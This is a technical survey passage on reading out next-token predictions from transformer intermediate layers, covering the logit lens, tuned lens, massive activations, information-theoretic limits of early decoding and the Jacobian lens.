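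Massive entries make the early-exit prediction uninformative at the positions where they occur. One entry of 2,600 in a vector of 4,096 brings the root mean square to at least 41, so normalisation shrinks an ordinary entry of 0.2 to about 0.005. The logit lens then decodes little except the massive entries. Sun and colleagues found that the values of these entries hardly depend on the input, so the prediction will hardly depend on it either. The flatness of the prediction depends on how W_U maps those dimensions to logits. In Llama 2 13B, Cancedda found that the first token's state is almost entirely dark through the middle layers, which would leave only small logits and a flat prediction.

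Massive activations at a few positions do not explain flat predictions at the others, because the model normalises each position separately. An enormous activation at the first token cannot increase the normalisation divisor at the fiftieth. In a text of 4,096 tokens, two such positions could change the average entropy by only about 0.005 nats. In some models, including Mixtral-8x7B and Llama 2 70B, massive activations also occur at other punctuation marks and at words such as "and" and "of", but these are a small minority of positions.

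Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose a broader account based on massive activations, called Mix-Compress-Refine. In roughly the first fifth of the layers, attention mixes information widely between tokens. Massive activations then appear, usually on the first token, and many attention heads direct most of their attention to that token. Since these heads copy almost nothing from it, little information is mixed, and the representations become compressed. In the last 15% of the layers, the tokens' states become more similar in length, attention heads focus on specific tokens, and the model refines its prediction.

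The "compression" in the compressed phase refers to a different entropy from that of the next-token predictions, so it should not be taken as the cause of flat predictions in the middle layers. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues put the states of all tokens in a matrix, one row per token, and measure how evenly its variation is spread over different directions. This entropy is low when one direction dominates. They prove that a single very long row is enough to cause this. If the first token's squared length is 100 times that of all the other tokens together, one direction accounts for at least 99% of the total, even if the other tokens are as varied as before. This entropy can therefore be very low while the entropy of the next-token predictions is very high, and we can infer little from it about any ordinary token.

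In their main experiment, they removed what the first MLP adds to the first token in Llama 3 8B. The massive activation disappeared, attention no longer concentrated on that token, and the matrix entropy stayed at 0.4–0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02. This is good evidence that massive activations cause both the compression and the concentrated attention. But they did not report the intermediate next-token predictions after the removal, so this experiment also does not show whether the predictions became sharper.

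They decoded the layers of intact models on Wikipedia text. Perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss in nats and equals the vocabulary size V for a uniform prediction, fell from above 10,000 in the early layers to between 10 and 25 at the end. Prediction entropy fell fastest towards the last phase. They mention the final normalisation for a separate multiple-choice test, but not for this one. If they left it out here, the growing length of ordinary states would account for part of the fall in entropy.

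In Llama, massive activations fade in the last few layers, where predictions also sharpen, which suggests a link. Evidence from GPT-2 weakens the case, because Sun and colleagues also found massive activations on its first token, but Ali and colleagues found that entropy in GPT models falls gradually. Massive activations could still have an indirect effect. If they stop attention heads from bringing in context during the middle layers, an ordinary position may not receive the information it needs until later. Its prediction would then be flat because the answer was missing, and rescaling the logits would not recover it.

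Sun and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 that could be used to test whether flat intermediate predictions depend on massive activations. Some versions had an extra learned bias in attention and some did not. They performed equally well, but the one with the bias had no massive activations. If its intermediate predictions were as flat as those of the standard version, massive activations could not be necessary for flatness, at least in a model of that size. Removing the massive activations from a finished model is a poor test. When Sun and colleagues set just four of them to zero in Llama 2 7B, the model's perplexity became infinite, and flat predictions in a broken model would prove little.

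## Is the prediction already there in a form the output layer cannot read?

The prediction is partly there already. Researchers can train a linear map that converts an intermediate layer's states into a form closer to what the output layer normally receives, and the resulting predictions are much closer to the model's final ones. But in the early layers of the largest GPT-2, the top token after this conversion still differs from the final one more than half the time.

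### Why the unembedding matrix misreads early states

The logit lens drops any constant vector that the later layers add, and this alone can flatten a prediction.

Suppose every state at some layer contains the same vector c, which is perpendicular to the part that depends on the input and three times as long. Suppose also that W_U maps c to zero, and that later layers remove c by adding −c. If we decode the state before they do, it is √10 (about 3.16) times as long as it would be without c. The final normalisation divides by that length, so the logits are smaller by the same factor. A token that would have led every other token by 13.02 logits, with 90% of the probability in GPT-2's vocabulary, now leads by only 4.1 and has about 0.1%. Subtracting c before decoding would restore the 90% without any further computation on the input.

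If W_U does not map c to zero, c raises the logits of the same tokens at every position. The prediction may then be fairly sharp, but its most likely tokens will have little to do with the text.

Belrose and colleagues measured this bias by averaging a layer's predictions over a large body of text, doing the same for the model's final predictions, and computing the KL divergence between the two averages. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens had a bias of 4 to 5 bits (2.8 to 3.5 nats), compared with only 0.0068 bits between the final predictions of two Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters. They argue that we therefore can't treat the sequence of early predictions as a record of the model updating on evidence, because anyone who knew the bias could guess the direction of the later changes.

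States at different layers also vary in different directions. A layer's covariance matrix shows how much each pair of entries in the state varies together across tokens. In Pythia 12B, two outlier dimensions appear at layer 4 and dominate this matrix from then on. A readout that relies on such dimensions being present, or on their being absent, will do badly at layers where the opposite is true. When these two dimensions are excluded, the covariance changes smoothly with depth, and layers further apart are less alike. But it often changes sharply at the last layer, which is the only one that W_U fits.

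If a layer encodes the next token in directions unrelated to the rows of W_U, the prediction will be nearly flat. Belrose and colleagues call this mismatch representational drift.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects both problems with an affine map, which is a matrix multiplication followed by the addition of a constant vector:

p_ℓ = softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

The vector b_ℓ adds the missing average, and the d × d matrix A_ℓ rotates and rescales the state. Each layer has its own A_ℓ and b_ℓ, which are trained while the model's weights stay fixed. Training starts with A_ℓ as the identity and b_ℓ as zero, in which case the formula reduces to the logit lens.

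Training minimises the average KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's prediction. Belrose and colleagues trained for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, a total of 66 million, mostly from text that the models' developers had held out from pretraining. A full set of maps took less than an hour on eight GPUs. For the largest GPT-2, each map has about 2.6 million parameters, whereas an unembedding matrix has 80 million. They also tried learning a new unembedding matrix for each layer, but this needed more training and often gave worse predictions.

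The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens throughout the network, in models of up to 20 billion parameters from several families. It was also much less biased. It gave plausible tokens well before layer 21 on GPT-Neo-2.7B, where the logit lens had failed, and better predictions on BLOOM and the smallest OPT model.

The BLOOM result also shows that a better readout is not always more confident. The logit lens assigned very high probability to the input token at many of BLOOM's layers, so a lens that matched the final output more closely would often have to be less confident.

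Belrose and colleagues applied each layer's map to the other layers of Pythia 12B to see how quickly the drift happens. Neighbouring layers could usually share a map with only a modest loss. The loss was larger between layers with less similar covariances (rank correlation −0.78), and maps from layers with the two outlier dimensions worked especially badly on layers without them. This fits the drift account, but distant layers also differ in what they have computed, so differences in covariance may not explain all of the loss.

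They then tested whether the lens relies on the same information as the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they found the directions in the residual stream that most affected the lens's prediction. They replaced the state's component along each direction with its average over the dataset and measured how much this changed the lens's prediction and the model's output. The two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model.

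A related test on Pythia 160M replaced the values along the ten most important directions with values from a different text. At every layer, the resulting change in the tuned lens's prediction resembled the change in the model's output somewhat more closely than the change in the logit lens's prediction did.

The tuned lens also gives a more meaningful estimate of when a prediction settles. For 11 multiple-choice tasks, Belrose and colleagues compared the layer at which Pythia 12B's top answer stopped changing with the training step at which the model learned that answer. We expect harder questions to settle at later layers and to be learned later in training. With the tuned lens, the correlation was positive on every task and higher than with the logit lens on eight. On QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with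 the logit lens.

### A simpler map from early to final states

Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) developed a similar method at the same time in *Jump to Conclusions*. They took 9,000 Wikipedia sentences, recorded the states at one random position in each, and used linear regression to predict the final state from an earlier one. Their map has no constant term, and they fitted it to minimise the squared error in the final state, without regard to the token prediction that state produces.

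Even so, on the 48-layer GPT-2, the map's top-1 agreement with the final output was more than 20 percentage points higher than the logit lens's at every layer up to 44. In the early layers, the map's agreement was between 28% and 45%, and its top token was among the model's final top ten 62–82% of the time.

The difference was even larger on BERT. Kao and colleagues had recovered visible input words from BERT's hidden layers without a map, whereas Yom Din and colleagues tested predictions of masked words. In the first ten layers, direct decoding almost never produced one of the model's final top ten tokens. They also checked the top five tokens at every layer for 50 sentences, and judged 85.4% of the tokens grammatically plausible with the map and 52.8% without it.

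One example sentence was "aldridge had shoulder surgery in", followed by a masked word. Decoding BERT's layer 12 directly gave "cyclist", "emergencies" and "seniors". Applying the map first gave "2009", "2008" and "2010", while the model's final predictions were "september", "november" and "december". So layer 12 already represented a date, in a form that BERT's output step couldn't decode. But even with the map, the layer gave years rather than the months that BERT finally predicted.

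### The logit lens in larger models

In the original tuned lens, the number of parameters in each map grows with the square of the model's width. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, reduced this number by restricting A_ℓ to the identity plus a low-rank matrix, usually of rank 64. For Llama 3.3 70B, this reduces each map from 67 million parameters to about 1 million. They trained these lenses on the residual stream and on the inputs and outputs of attention and MLP blocks.

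One experiment decoded the output of every attention head on 200 toxic prompts and ranked the heads by the number of toxic words among the top 50 tokens. The same work also repeated the original tuned lens study's comparisons of settling depth and causal influence.

| | GPT-2 Small | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head rankings, logit lens and trained lens (rank correlation) | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
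| Head rankings, two trained lenses (rank correlation) | 0.61 | 0.41 | – |
| Top five heads shared by logit lens and trained lens | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Logit lens settles within one layer of the full tuned lens | 45% | 25% | – |
| Low-rank lenses settle within one layer of the full tuned lens | 69–77% | 31–38% | – |
| Causal test, logit lens (rank correlation) | 0.40 | 0.52–0.65 | – |
| Causal test, trained lenses (rank correlation) | 0.57–0.71 | 0.52–0.65 | – |

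The other rows support a weaker conclusion than the first row, which suggests that the logit lens becomes almost useless at 70 billion parameters. Most heads produce hardly any toxic words, so their order is largely noise, and the two trained lenses also agree less with each other in the larger model. At 70B, the logit lens and the trained lenses still pick the same top five heads. In the causal test on the 8B model, Pettyjohn and colleagues report one range for all the lenses, and the logit lens is no longer clearly worse than the others.

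They also used the lenses to select a layer at which to add a missing fact to the residual stream. The logit lens led them to an effective layer on GPT-2, but to the last layer on both Llama models. Adding the fact there at four times its normal strength gave 34% of the best possible improvement on the 8B model and 66% on the 70B model, compared with 61% and 82% at the layers selected with their preferred trained lens. However, another of their trained lenses also led to the last layer on the 8B model, so the training objective matters as well as whether the lens has a trained map.

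Direct decoding therefore seems likely to become less reliable in larger models. But these tests concern attention heads, settling depth and interventions, and none measures how far the logit lens's next-token prediction is from the model's output. They do not establish that early predictions are flatter in larger models, or that translation would sharpen them more.

### Image tokens, where translation hardly helps

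In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) studied language models that take images as input. A vision encoder turns each patch of the image into a vector, and a small trained network converts the vector into a visual token that the language model processes like a word. They decoded the visual tokens at various layers and asked GPT-5 whether any of the top five words described the patch or was related to the image. GPT-5's answer matched the majority of human annotators in 84% of 1,020 cases.

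The tuned lens raised the share of interpretable tokens in one of four combinations of language model and vision encoder, from 7.1% to 8.9%, and lowered it in the other three. In the combination where the logit lens worked best, the share fell from 34.3% to 25.2%. The tuned lens raised the share in that combination's early layers but lowered it by 31–44 percentage points in the late ones.

Yet the states did contain recognisable information about the image. Krojer and colleagues compared each visual token with the intermediate states of words in about three million short image descriptions, and the nearest matches were interpretable for 62–77% of the tokens in the same four combinations.

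The tuned lens probably fails here because it imitates the model's output, and nothing trained the output at the image positions to describe the patch. These models learned from their predictions of caption words. A map can therefore reproduce their output at the image positions without recovering the content of the image. This makes the experiment weak evidence against translation for ordinary text, but it shows that a state can contain a lot of information and still give a poor early-exit prediction after translation.

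### Does the trained map supply the answer itself?

A sufficiently flexible reader could produce the right answer from a state in which the model had not yet worked it out. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) provides an example. Billa trained a small nonlinear network at each layer of Gemma-2-2B to adjust the state so that the output step would give the correct answer to simple questions. On geography questions such as "Paris is the capital of", the best of these networks reached 100% accuracy, while the logit lens never exceeded 28%. Billa concludes instead that the answers are already present in a nonlinear form.

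But Gemma itself answers only 60.1% of the geography questions correctly, so the network must have learned some of the answers from its training examples. The same could be true of sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,", where the network reaches 91% at layer 5. It only needs to detect "Wednesday" in the state, because it can learn from its training examples that "Thursday" comes next.

The tuned lens is less vulnerable to this problem. Its map is affine and is trained to match the model's own output, so learning facts that the output does not reflect would not lower its loss. It also reads one position at a time, so it cannot use a word from earlier in the text unless attention has already carried that information forward. However, it can lower its loss by learning predictions that the model computes only in later layers. Before the first layer, the state after "San" contains little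 more than that token and its position, but an affine map could still learn that "Francisco" often follows.

The causal tests only partly address this objection. They make it unlikely that the lens relies on patterns the model doesn't use. But a direction that identifies the current token would affect the outputs of both the lens and the model, even if the model had not yet used it to predict anything.

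Better evidence comes from prompts that contain wrongly labelled examples. Belrose and colleagues gave such prompts to BLOOM and two GPT-Neo models on SICK, a task about whether one sentence follows from another. The tuned lens's accuracy peaked at 40–45% in an early layer, then fell to chance at the output. The lens was trained to match the final output, but its early predictions here were more accurate than the final ones, so it can't simply have been reproducing what the later layers would do. The early states must have contained some information about the right answer. The margin over chance is fairly small, though, since guessing among the task's three possible answers would be right about 33% of the time.

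The maps also transfer between related models. A tuned lens trained on LLaMA 13B worked nearly as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 13B, as a lens trained on Vicuna itself. We would expect this if the maps mostly convert between coordinate systems that fine-tuning does not change.

The tuned lens seems to recover information that the logit lens misreads, but it probably also anticipates some of what the later layers compute. The work introducing the Jacobian lens, which is not trained to match the output, makes a similar criticism, that a tuned lens can "skip ahead" of the model's intermediate steps. Any improvement over the logit lens is therefore closer to an upper limit on the misreading that the tuned lens corrects than to an exact measure of it.

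### How much of the gap translation removes

The best figures on the remaining KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the final output come from GPT-2 Small. Pettyjohn and colleagues found that full affine maps left an average of 0.54 nats over 12 layers, and only 0.04 nats at the last of them. In the first four layers, maps of rank 64 left about 1.02 nats.

The correction involves more than one bad direction. Adding a rank-1 matrix to the identity, along with the constant vector, left an average divergence of 1.04 nats, almost twice as much as with a full matrix. A rank-64 matrix left 0.60 nats, close to the result for the full matrix.

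We can roughly estimate the gap before translation from the logit lens's bias on GPT-Neo-2.7B, which is 2.8 to 3.5 nats in most layers. This bias is the KL divergence between two average distributions, which can never exceed the average divergence between the individual ones, so the logit lens was on average at least that far from the output in those layers. If GPT-2 Small started from the same distance, full maps would remove about 80% of the divergence overall, and rank-64 maps about two thirds of it in the first four layers. But the logit lens works better on GPT-2 than on GPT-Neo, so GPT-2 probably had a smaller gap, and translation may have removed a smaller share of it.

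Top-1 agreement improves much less. In the early layers of the largest GPT-2, the top prediction from Yom Din and colleagues' map matched the final output 28–45% of the time, more than 20 percentage points above the logit lens. The map closed between about a fifth and just under half of the logit lens's gap to full agreement. A map trained on KL divergence might close more, since theirs was not fitted to the predictions.

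The two measures differ partly because a lens can reduce the KL divergence a lot without using any information from the text. If A_ℓ were zero, the lens would give the same prediction everywhere, and training would bring that prediction close to the average frequency of each token. This would remove most of the bias, but the top token would always be the most common one, so it would be right only where that token was the correct answer. The prediction would also be broad, since many tokens are fairly common. The KL divergence can therefore fall a lot while the prediction stays flat. A direct test would compare the prediction's entropy before and after translation at positions where the final output is sharp.

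The benefit of translation is also limited when measured in layers. On Billa's five types of question, the logit lens never gives the right answer in layers 0 to 15 of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers, and accuracy rises sharply between layers 18 and 24. A tuned lens makes the answers appear 2–5 layers earlier. They are still missing from roughly the first half of the network, either because the model has not yet computed them or because it represents them in a form that an affine map cannot decode.

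## What has the model not yet worked out at an early layer?

Even the best possible decoding gives a flat prediction if the model has not yet computed enough to single out one answer. If a readout cannot tell apart prompts with different answers, its best prediction spreads probability over all of those answers.

### Why the best prediction from partial information is flat

Suppose a readout can use only a summary s of the hidden state h_ℓ. Many prompts share the same s but lead to different final distributions p_L, and the readout has to give all of them the same prediction q. Its average KL divergence to the output is

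E[KL(p_L ‖ q) | s] = −Σ p̄_s(v) ln q(v) − E[H(p_L) | s]

where p̄_s is the average of the final distributions over the prompts that share s. The second term doesn't depend on q. The first is smallest when q equals p̄_s, so the best prediction is the average of the possible outputs. The divergence that remains is

H(p̄_s) − E[H(p_L) | s]

The entropy of the best prediction equals the average entropy of the outputs plus the remaining KL divergence. A KL divergence can't be negative, so the best prediction has at least as much entropy as the outputs have on average, a property called the concavity of entropy. For an ideal readout, the added flatness therefore measures exactly how much of the output the summary leaves undetermined.

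For example, a readout might be unable to distinguish two equally common prompts. The model's final output is 95% "Paris" for one and 95% "Rome" for the other, with the remaining 5% on the same third token in both cases. Each output has an entropy of 0.20 nats. The best single prediction for both prompts is the average of the two outputs, which gives 47.5% to each city and 5% to the third token and has an entropy of 0.86 nats. If the readout could not distinguish 1,000 equally common prompts, each with a different answer at 95% and the same token at 5%, the best prediction would have an entropy of 6.8 nats, even though each final output would still have an entropy of 0.20 nats.

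Multiplying the logits would leave "Paris" and "Rome" tied and move the prediction further from both outputs.

The inequality holds on average but can fail for a single prompt. If one of two similar prompts has a nearly certain output and the other's is evenly spread, the average of the two outputs is sharper than the second. The summary s is also an idealisation, because a tuned lens receives the whole state but its affine map limits how it can use that state.

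### With no information, the best prediction is token frequencies

If s contains nothing about the text, p̄_s is the model's average prediction over all text. For a well-trained model, this is close to how often each token occurs. An ideal readout matches the model's output on average, however little information s contains, so it has none of the bias that Belrose and colleagues found in the logit lens.

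Token frequencies are flat, but far from uniform. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on LLM Tokenizers* (Erdogan, Gorle and colleagues, 2026) measured them on English web text with vocabularies of 16,000 tokens. The entropy reached about 10.5 bits, or 7.3 nats, which is equivalent to an even spread over roughly 1,450 tokens. An even spread over all 16,000 would have 9.7 nats. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ten most common tokens make up 23–25% of the text in English Wikipedia. If every token in GPT-2's vocabulary were equally common, any ten would make up 0.02%.

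A nearly uniform prediction is flatter than a lack of information can explain, which suggests that the output step decodes the state incorrectly or that the logits are too small. If the output step had no usable information about the text, we would expect its prediction to resemble token frequencies. Entropy alone can't distinguish the two cases, because an incorrectly decoded state can also produce 7 nats, with the probability spread over the wrong tokens, so we need to check which tokens get the probability.

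Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues decoded early layers directly and found perplexities above 10,000. A readout that ignored the text and predicted token frequencies would have a perplexity of about 1,450 with Erdogan and colleagues' vocabulary, and probably a few thousand at most with a larger one. The early-layer predictions were worse than this, so missing information can't be the only problem.

Gupta and colleagues compared the logit lens with the tuned lens. In early layers, the logit lens's top token was usually outside the 1,000 most common tokens, and in Pythia-6.9B the lens gave common tokens far too little probability. The tuned lens's average prediction matched the model's average output. The tuned lens is trained toward this match, so the match doesn't show how much the early states reveal about a particular text. But it does suggest that much of the logit lens's early flatness comes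 from decoding the states incorrectly, while the flatness that remains with the tuned lens could come from information missing from the states.

Complete models also fall back on token frequencies when the context gives them little to go on. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, used linear regression to find a vector d_prior that the unembedding matrix turns into approximately the token frequencies of a large text collection. They found one in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models with 0.4 to 405 billion parameters. They then split the normalised final state into a multiple λ of this vector and a remainder perpendicular to it, which turns the prediction into

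p(v) ∝ p_freq(v)^λ · L(v)

where p_freq(v) is the token's frequency and L(v) is the support it gets from the rest of the state. At λ = 1 the frequencies count in full, and at λ = 0 they don't count at all.

On Wikipedia passages, λ started high and fell as the context grew. When Liu and colleagues switched to a different article partway through, λ jumped and then fell again. When they shuffled the tokens, λ stayed high, so a longer context alone doesn't reduce it. λ was also higher for "In this world, we can find the" than for "In the Louvre, we can find the".

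These measurements come from the final state, so they show what a complete model does with little context, not what an early layer contains. But they make token frequencies a plausible default for the tuned lens, which can approximate those frequencies by adding a constant vector. In Pythia, this vector appears within the first few thousand training steps. That fits an earlier finding in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) that language models first learn to predict from token frequencies and then from pairs of neighbouring tokens.

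### A state can identify the prompt without revealing the answer

In one sense, an early state keeps all the information in the prompt. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts give different states at the last position of a standard decoder-only transformer, with probability one over the random initial weights. This remains true after any finite number of training steps. They also compared about 5 billion pairs drawn from 100,000 prompts and found no two prompts with the same state at any layer they tested.

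A readout with no limits on what it can compute could therefore recover the prompt from an early state, run the whole model on it and give the exact final distribution. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails to find information in a state, the information is still there.

Two states can differ by too little for a simple readout to use the difference. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between the states of any two prompts was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. Part of this increase may only reflect the growing length of the state vectors.

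The method that Nikolaou and colleagues use to recover prompts also shows how much computation the readout would need. At each position in turn, it runs the model on candidate tokens and keeps the one whose state matches the recorded state. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without a mistake, in 28 seconds on average. But it needs the states at every position, and it repeatedly runs the model's own layers. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from the last state alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes recovery as having a single correct answer that is difficult to compute.

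Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information in a way that takes this difficulty into account. They fix a set 𝒱 of permitted prediction methods and define the usable information that X gives about Y as

I_𝒱(X → Y) = H_𝒱(Y | ∅) − H_𝒱(Y | X)

Here H_𝒱(Y | X) is the lowest average loss that any method in 𝒱 can reach with access to X, and H_𝒱(Y | ∅) is the lowest without it. Processing X can increase the usable information about Y, even though in ordinary information theory it can never add information. For example, decrypting a message adds no information in the ordinary sense, because a reader with unlimited computing power could have broken the code, but it makes the message far more useful to everyone else.

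Layers can add usable information in the same way. If 𝒱 contains the predictions that a tuned lens can make, "not yet worked out" means that the state contains little information about the output that a tuned lens can use. What counts as "not yet worked out" therefore depends on 𝒱, since a more powerful readout, such as Billa's nonlinear networks, can do some of the later layers' computation itself.

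*Darkness Visible* (2026) reports how often each lens's top token was the actual next token in the text, for a 12-layer model on 204,800 tokens.

| Decoded after | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Layer 1 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Layer 4 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| Layer 8 | 17.0% | 24.6% |
| Layer 10 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| Layer 12 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

After the first layer, the logit lens is 36 percentage points less accurate than the full model, and the tuned lens recovers only six of those points. Its advantage over the logit lens is at most 8.2 points at any layer. An affine map therefore cannot recover most of the accuracy that early layers lack, so the later layers have to supply it.

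How much work remains at an early layer depends on the token. "Lincoln" after "Abraham" is the top prediction from the first layer onwards. In another example, "moon" overtakes "planet" only at layer 11, and in a sentence about the speed of light, "second" becomes the top prediction only at layer 12. A correct top prediction at an earlier layer can also be lost by the end. The tuned lens ranks the right token first at some layer for about 47% of tokens, compared with 39% at the final layer.

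### Common tokens come first, and most get replaced

Gupta and colleagues tracked the tuned lens's top token across the layers of GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B, using Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top tokens were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about 33% at the last layer. Tokens outside the 1,000 most common made up only about 10% of the early top predictions and became much more frequent in later layers.

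By its final layer, Pythia-6.9B had replaced most of its first-layer predictions, including about 80% of those among the ten most common tokens and nearly all of those outside the 100 most common. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "Guess-then-Refine", in which the model starts with statistical guesses and replaces them as later layers add context.

The averaging argument predicts much of this pattern. A readout with no information about the text would rank the most common token first every time, even though a word like "the" makes up only 4–5% of Wikipedia. Looking only at the top token therefore exaggerates the role of common words. These ten tokens can rank first 75% of the time without getting 75% of the probability.

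Still, the first-layer predictions probably contain some information about the text. If they were unrelated to it, a prediction of "the" would survive to the final layer only as often as "the" is the final top token overall. The ten most common tokens combined make up only about 33% of the final top predictions, so a 20% survival rate seems too high for chance.

It's less clear that the model itself makes these predictions. The logit lens doesn't show them, so they may exist only in the output of the tuned lens, as the best it can produce from a state with little information it can use. If so, the later layers don't have to remove a prediction of "the".

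Gupta and colleagues argue that the preference for common tokens comes from the early states. They point out that the lens has the same training objective at every layer, yet common tokens dominate only at the early ones. We'd also expect this pattern if the lens had less information to use at those layers.

They also retrained the lens on Pythia-6.9B with the contribution of "the" to the loss reduced by a factor of 1,000. "The" remained the second most frequent top token in early layers. This is good evidence against a simple training bias, but Liu and colleagues' result suggests another explanation. If common tokens share a direction in the unembedding matrix, a lens that learns to raise the scores of "of" and "and" will also raise the score of "the". Reducing the weight of all the common tokens at once would be a better test.

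### Multiple-choice options arrive before the answer

On multiple-choice questions, the model seems to find the possible answers first and choose between them later. Gupta and colleagues gave the models four worked examples and then a question, and used the tuned lens to track the rank of each permitted answer across layers. On MMLU, the options A, B, C and D usually reached the top ranks within the first half of the layers, but the leading option kept changing after that. On SST, where the model labels a text "positive" or "negative", "positive" stayed ahead on average until the last layer.

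Between these two stages, a prediction can be concentrated on a few tokens without favoring any one answer. If A, B, C and D shared all the probability equally, the entropy would be 1.39 nats, which is very low for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

Gupta and colleagues used activation patching to test the two stages without a lens. They ran the model on an SST prompt, copied the state from the position where it was about to answer, and put that state into the same layer and position of an MMLU run. The remaining layers then ran as usual. The model still answered with one of the letters A to D when they replaced an early state, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they replaced a later one.

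So the set of possible answers becomes fixed at the last position somewhere in between. Until then, later layers can still take the options from the rest of the prompt, whatever the state at the last position contained. This is stronger evidence than a lens can give that the work is unfinished, because it shows how the model uses the state. But it applies only to the last position, and earlier positions may already represent the options.

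The layer where the lens first ranked all the options at the top matched the switch in the patching test for three of the four models. The two didn't match for Llama3-8B, where lower-case letters and the word "neutral", which wasn't an option, also ranked near the top.

### Which tokens settle late

Function words reach the top rank at much earlier layers than content words. In both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, when the final prediction was a determiner such as "the", it first ranked top around layer 5 of 32 on average. Nouns, verbs and adjectives first ranked top closer to layer 20. At layer 10, the tuned lens's top token was almost twice as likely to match the output if the output was a function word or punctuation mark.

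Part of this difference comes from the default prediction. A lens that ranked "the" first at every layer of every prompt would seem to settle early wherever the output was "the", even if the model had computed nothing. Gupta and colleagues found the same order when they recorded the layer at which a token last reached the top rank, but that measure has the same weakness. We would need to compare the results with a predictor that uses only token frequencies to find out how much earlier the model really works out function words.

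This objection applies less to facts whose answers have several tokens. Gupta and colleagues used questions from MQuAKE, a collection of facts, that the model answered correctly. For three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, the first token reached the top rank around layer 27 on average, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. In an answer like "New York City", choosing "New" requires knowing the fact, while "York" and "City" follow fairly easily from the words before them.

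Single-token answers became the top prediction earlier than the first token of longer answers, at around layer 15 compared with layer 25 in Pythia-6.9B. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model may have to anticipate the rest of a long answer. But tokenizers tend to give single tokens to common words, so word frequency could also explain the gap. The gap disappeared for wrong answers, but later tokens in an answer still generally settled before the first.

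In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) separated word frequency from task difficulty. They gave five Pythia models sequences of unrelated words in which the same run of five words appears twice. After the second run, the model has to repeat the word that followed the first run. The rule is the same for every sequence, but they drew the words from groups that differed in frequency in Pythia's training data and were matched for word length.

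With the logit lens, predictions of rare words converged to the final output 78–90% of the way through the layers, compared with 61–72% for common words. The tuned lens also showed a delay in all five models. The delay between the most common and rarest groups ranged from about 6% to 21% of the model's depth with the tuned lens, compared with 8% to 28% with the logit lens, so misreading by the logit lens can't account for most of it. However, the tuned lenses were trained on random token sequences, which may have made them less accurate on this task.

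Rare words don't seem to need a different computation. In the four larger models, accuracy was at least 92.9% in every frequency group. When Bayat Makou and colleagues swapped states between sequences of rare and common words, the output followed the swapped state at least 94% of the time. Neither the length of a word's embedding vector nor differences in which components the model used explained the delay. The researchers don't identify the cause, but they note that late MLP layers contribute slightly more to rare words.

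The default towards common tokens is one possible cause. A typical word in the most common group is about 43 times as frequent as one in the rarest group. In Liu and colleagues' formula with λ = 1, the rare word would need about 3.8 more logits of support from the context to reach the same probability. If support builds up at a similar rate for both words, the rare one will become the top prediction at a later layer, even though the model does the same work in each case. Measuring λ at each layer of the copying task would test this.

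Difficulty probably matters as well. Belrose and colleagues found that answers learned late in training also settle at later layers. This is consistent with difficulty playing a role, but it doesn't separate difficulty from frequency, because a model may learn an answer late if it rarely saw it.

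## What do the middle layers hold instead of the next token?

A middle layer can hold a lot of information about a text and still predict the next token badly, because later layers and positions use that information for other things. Neel Nanda (2026), in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". After processing "Jordan", the model has retrieved "basketball" and other facts about him, such as "Chicago". Neither word is likely to come straight after "Jordan". The model keeps them in the state at that position, and attention later carries "basketball" to the position of "of".

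The next-token prediction at "Jordan" should therefore give "basketball" little probability at any depth, even if the middle layers represent it clearly. To see such content, we need a readout that isn't limited to the next token.

### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes the Jacobian lens, a tool built at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. The lens estimates which words an internal state makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text, averaged over many contexts.

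Let h_ℓ,t be the state after layer ℓ at position t, and let h_final,t′ be the final state at position t′, which is either t or a later position. The Jacobian ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t describes how a small change in the earlier state affects the final one. It is a d × d matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which entry i of the final state changes with entry j of the earlier state. It covers every route through the remaining layers, including attention from later positions back to t.

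This matrix differs between texts and between pairs of positions. Gurnee and colleagues average it over t, over t′ and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

They then multiply any state at that layer by this one matrix and apply the usual output step:

p_ℓ = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. The two lenses agree closely in the last few layers, where little computation remains.

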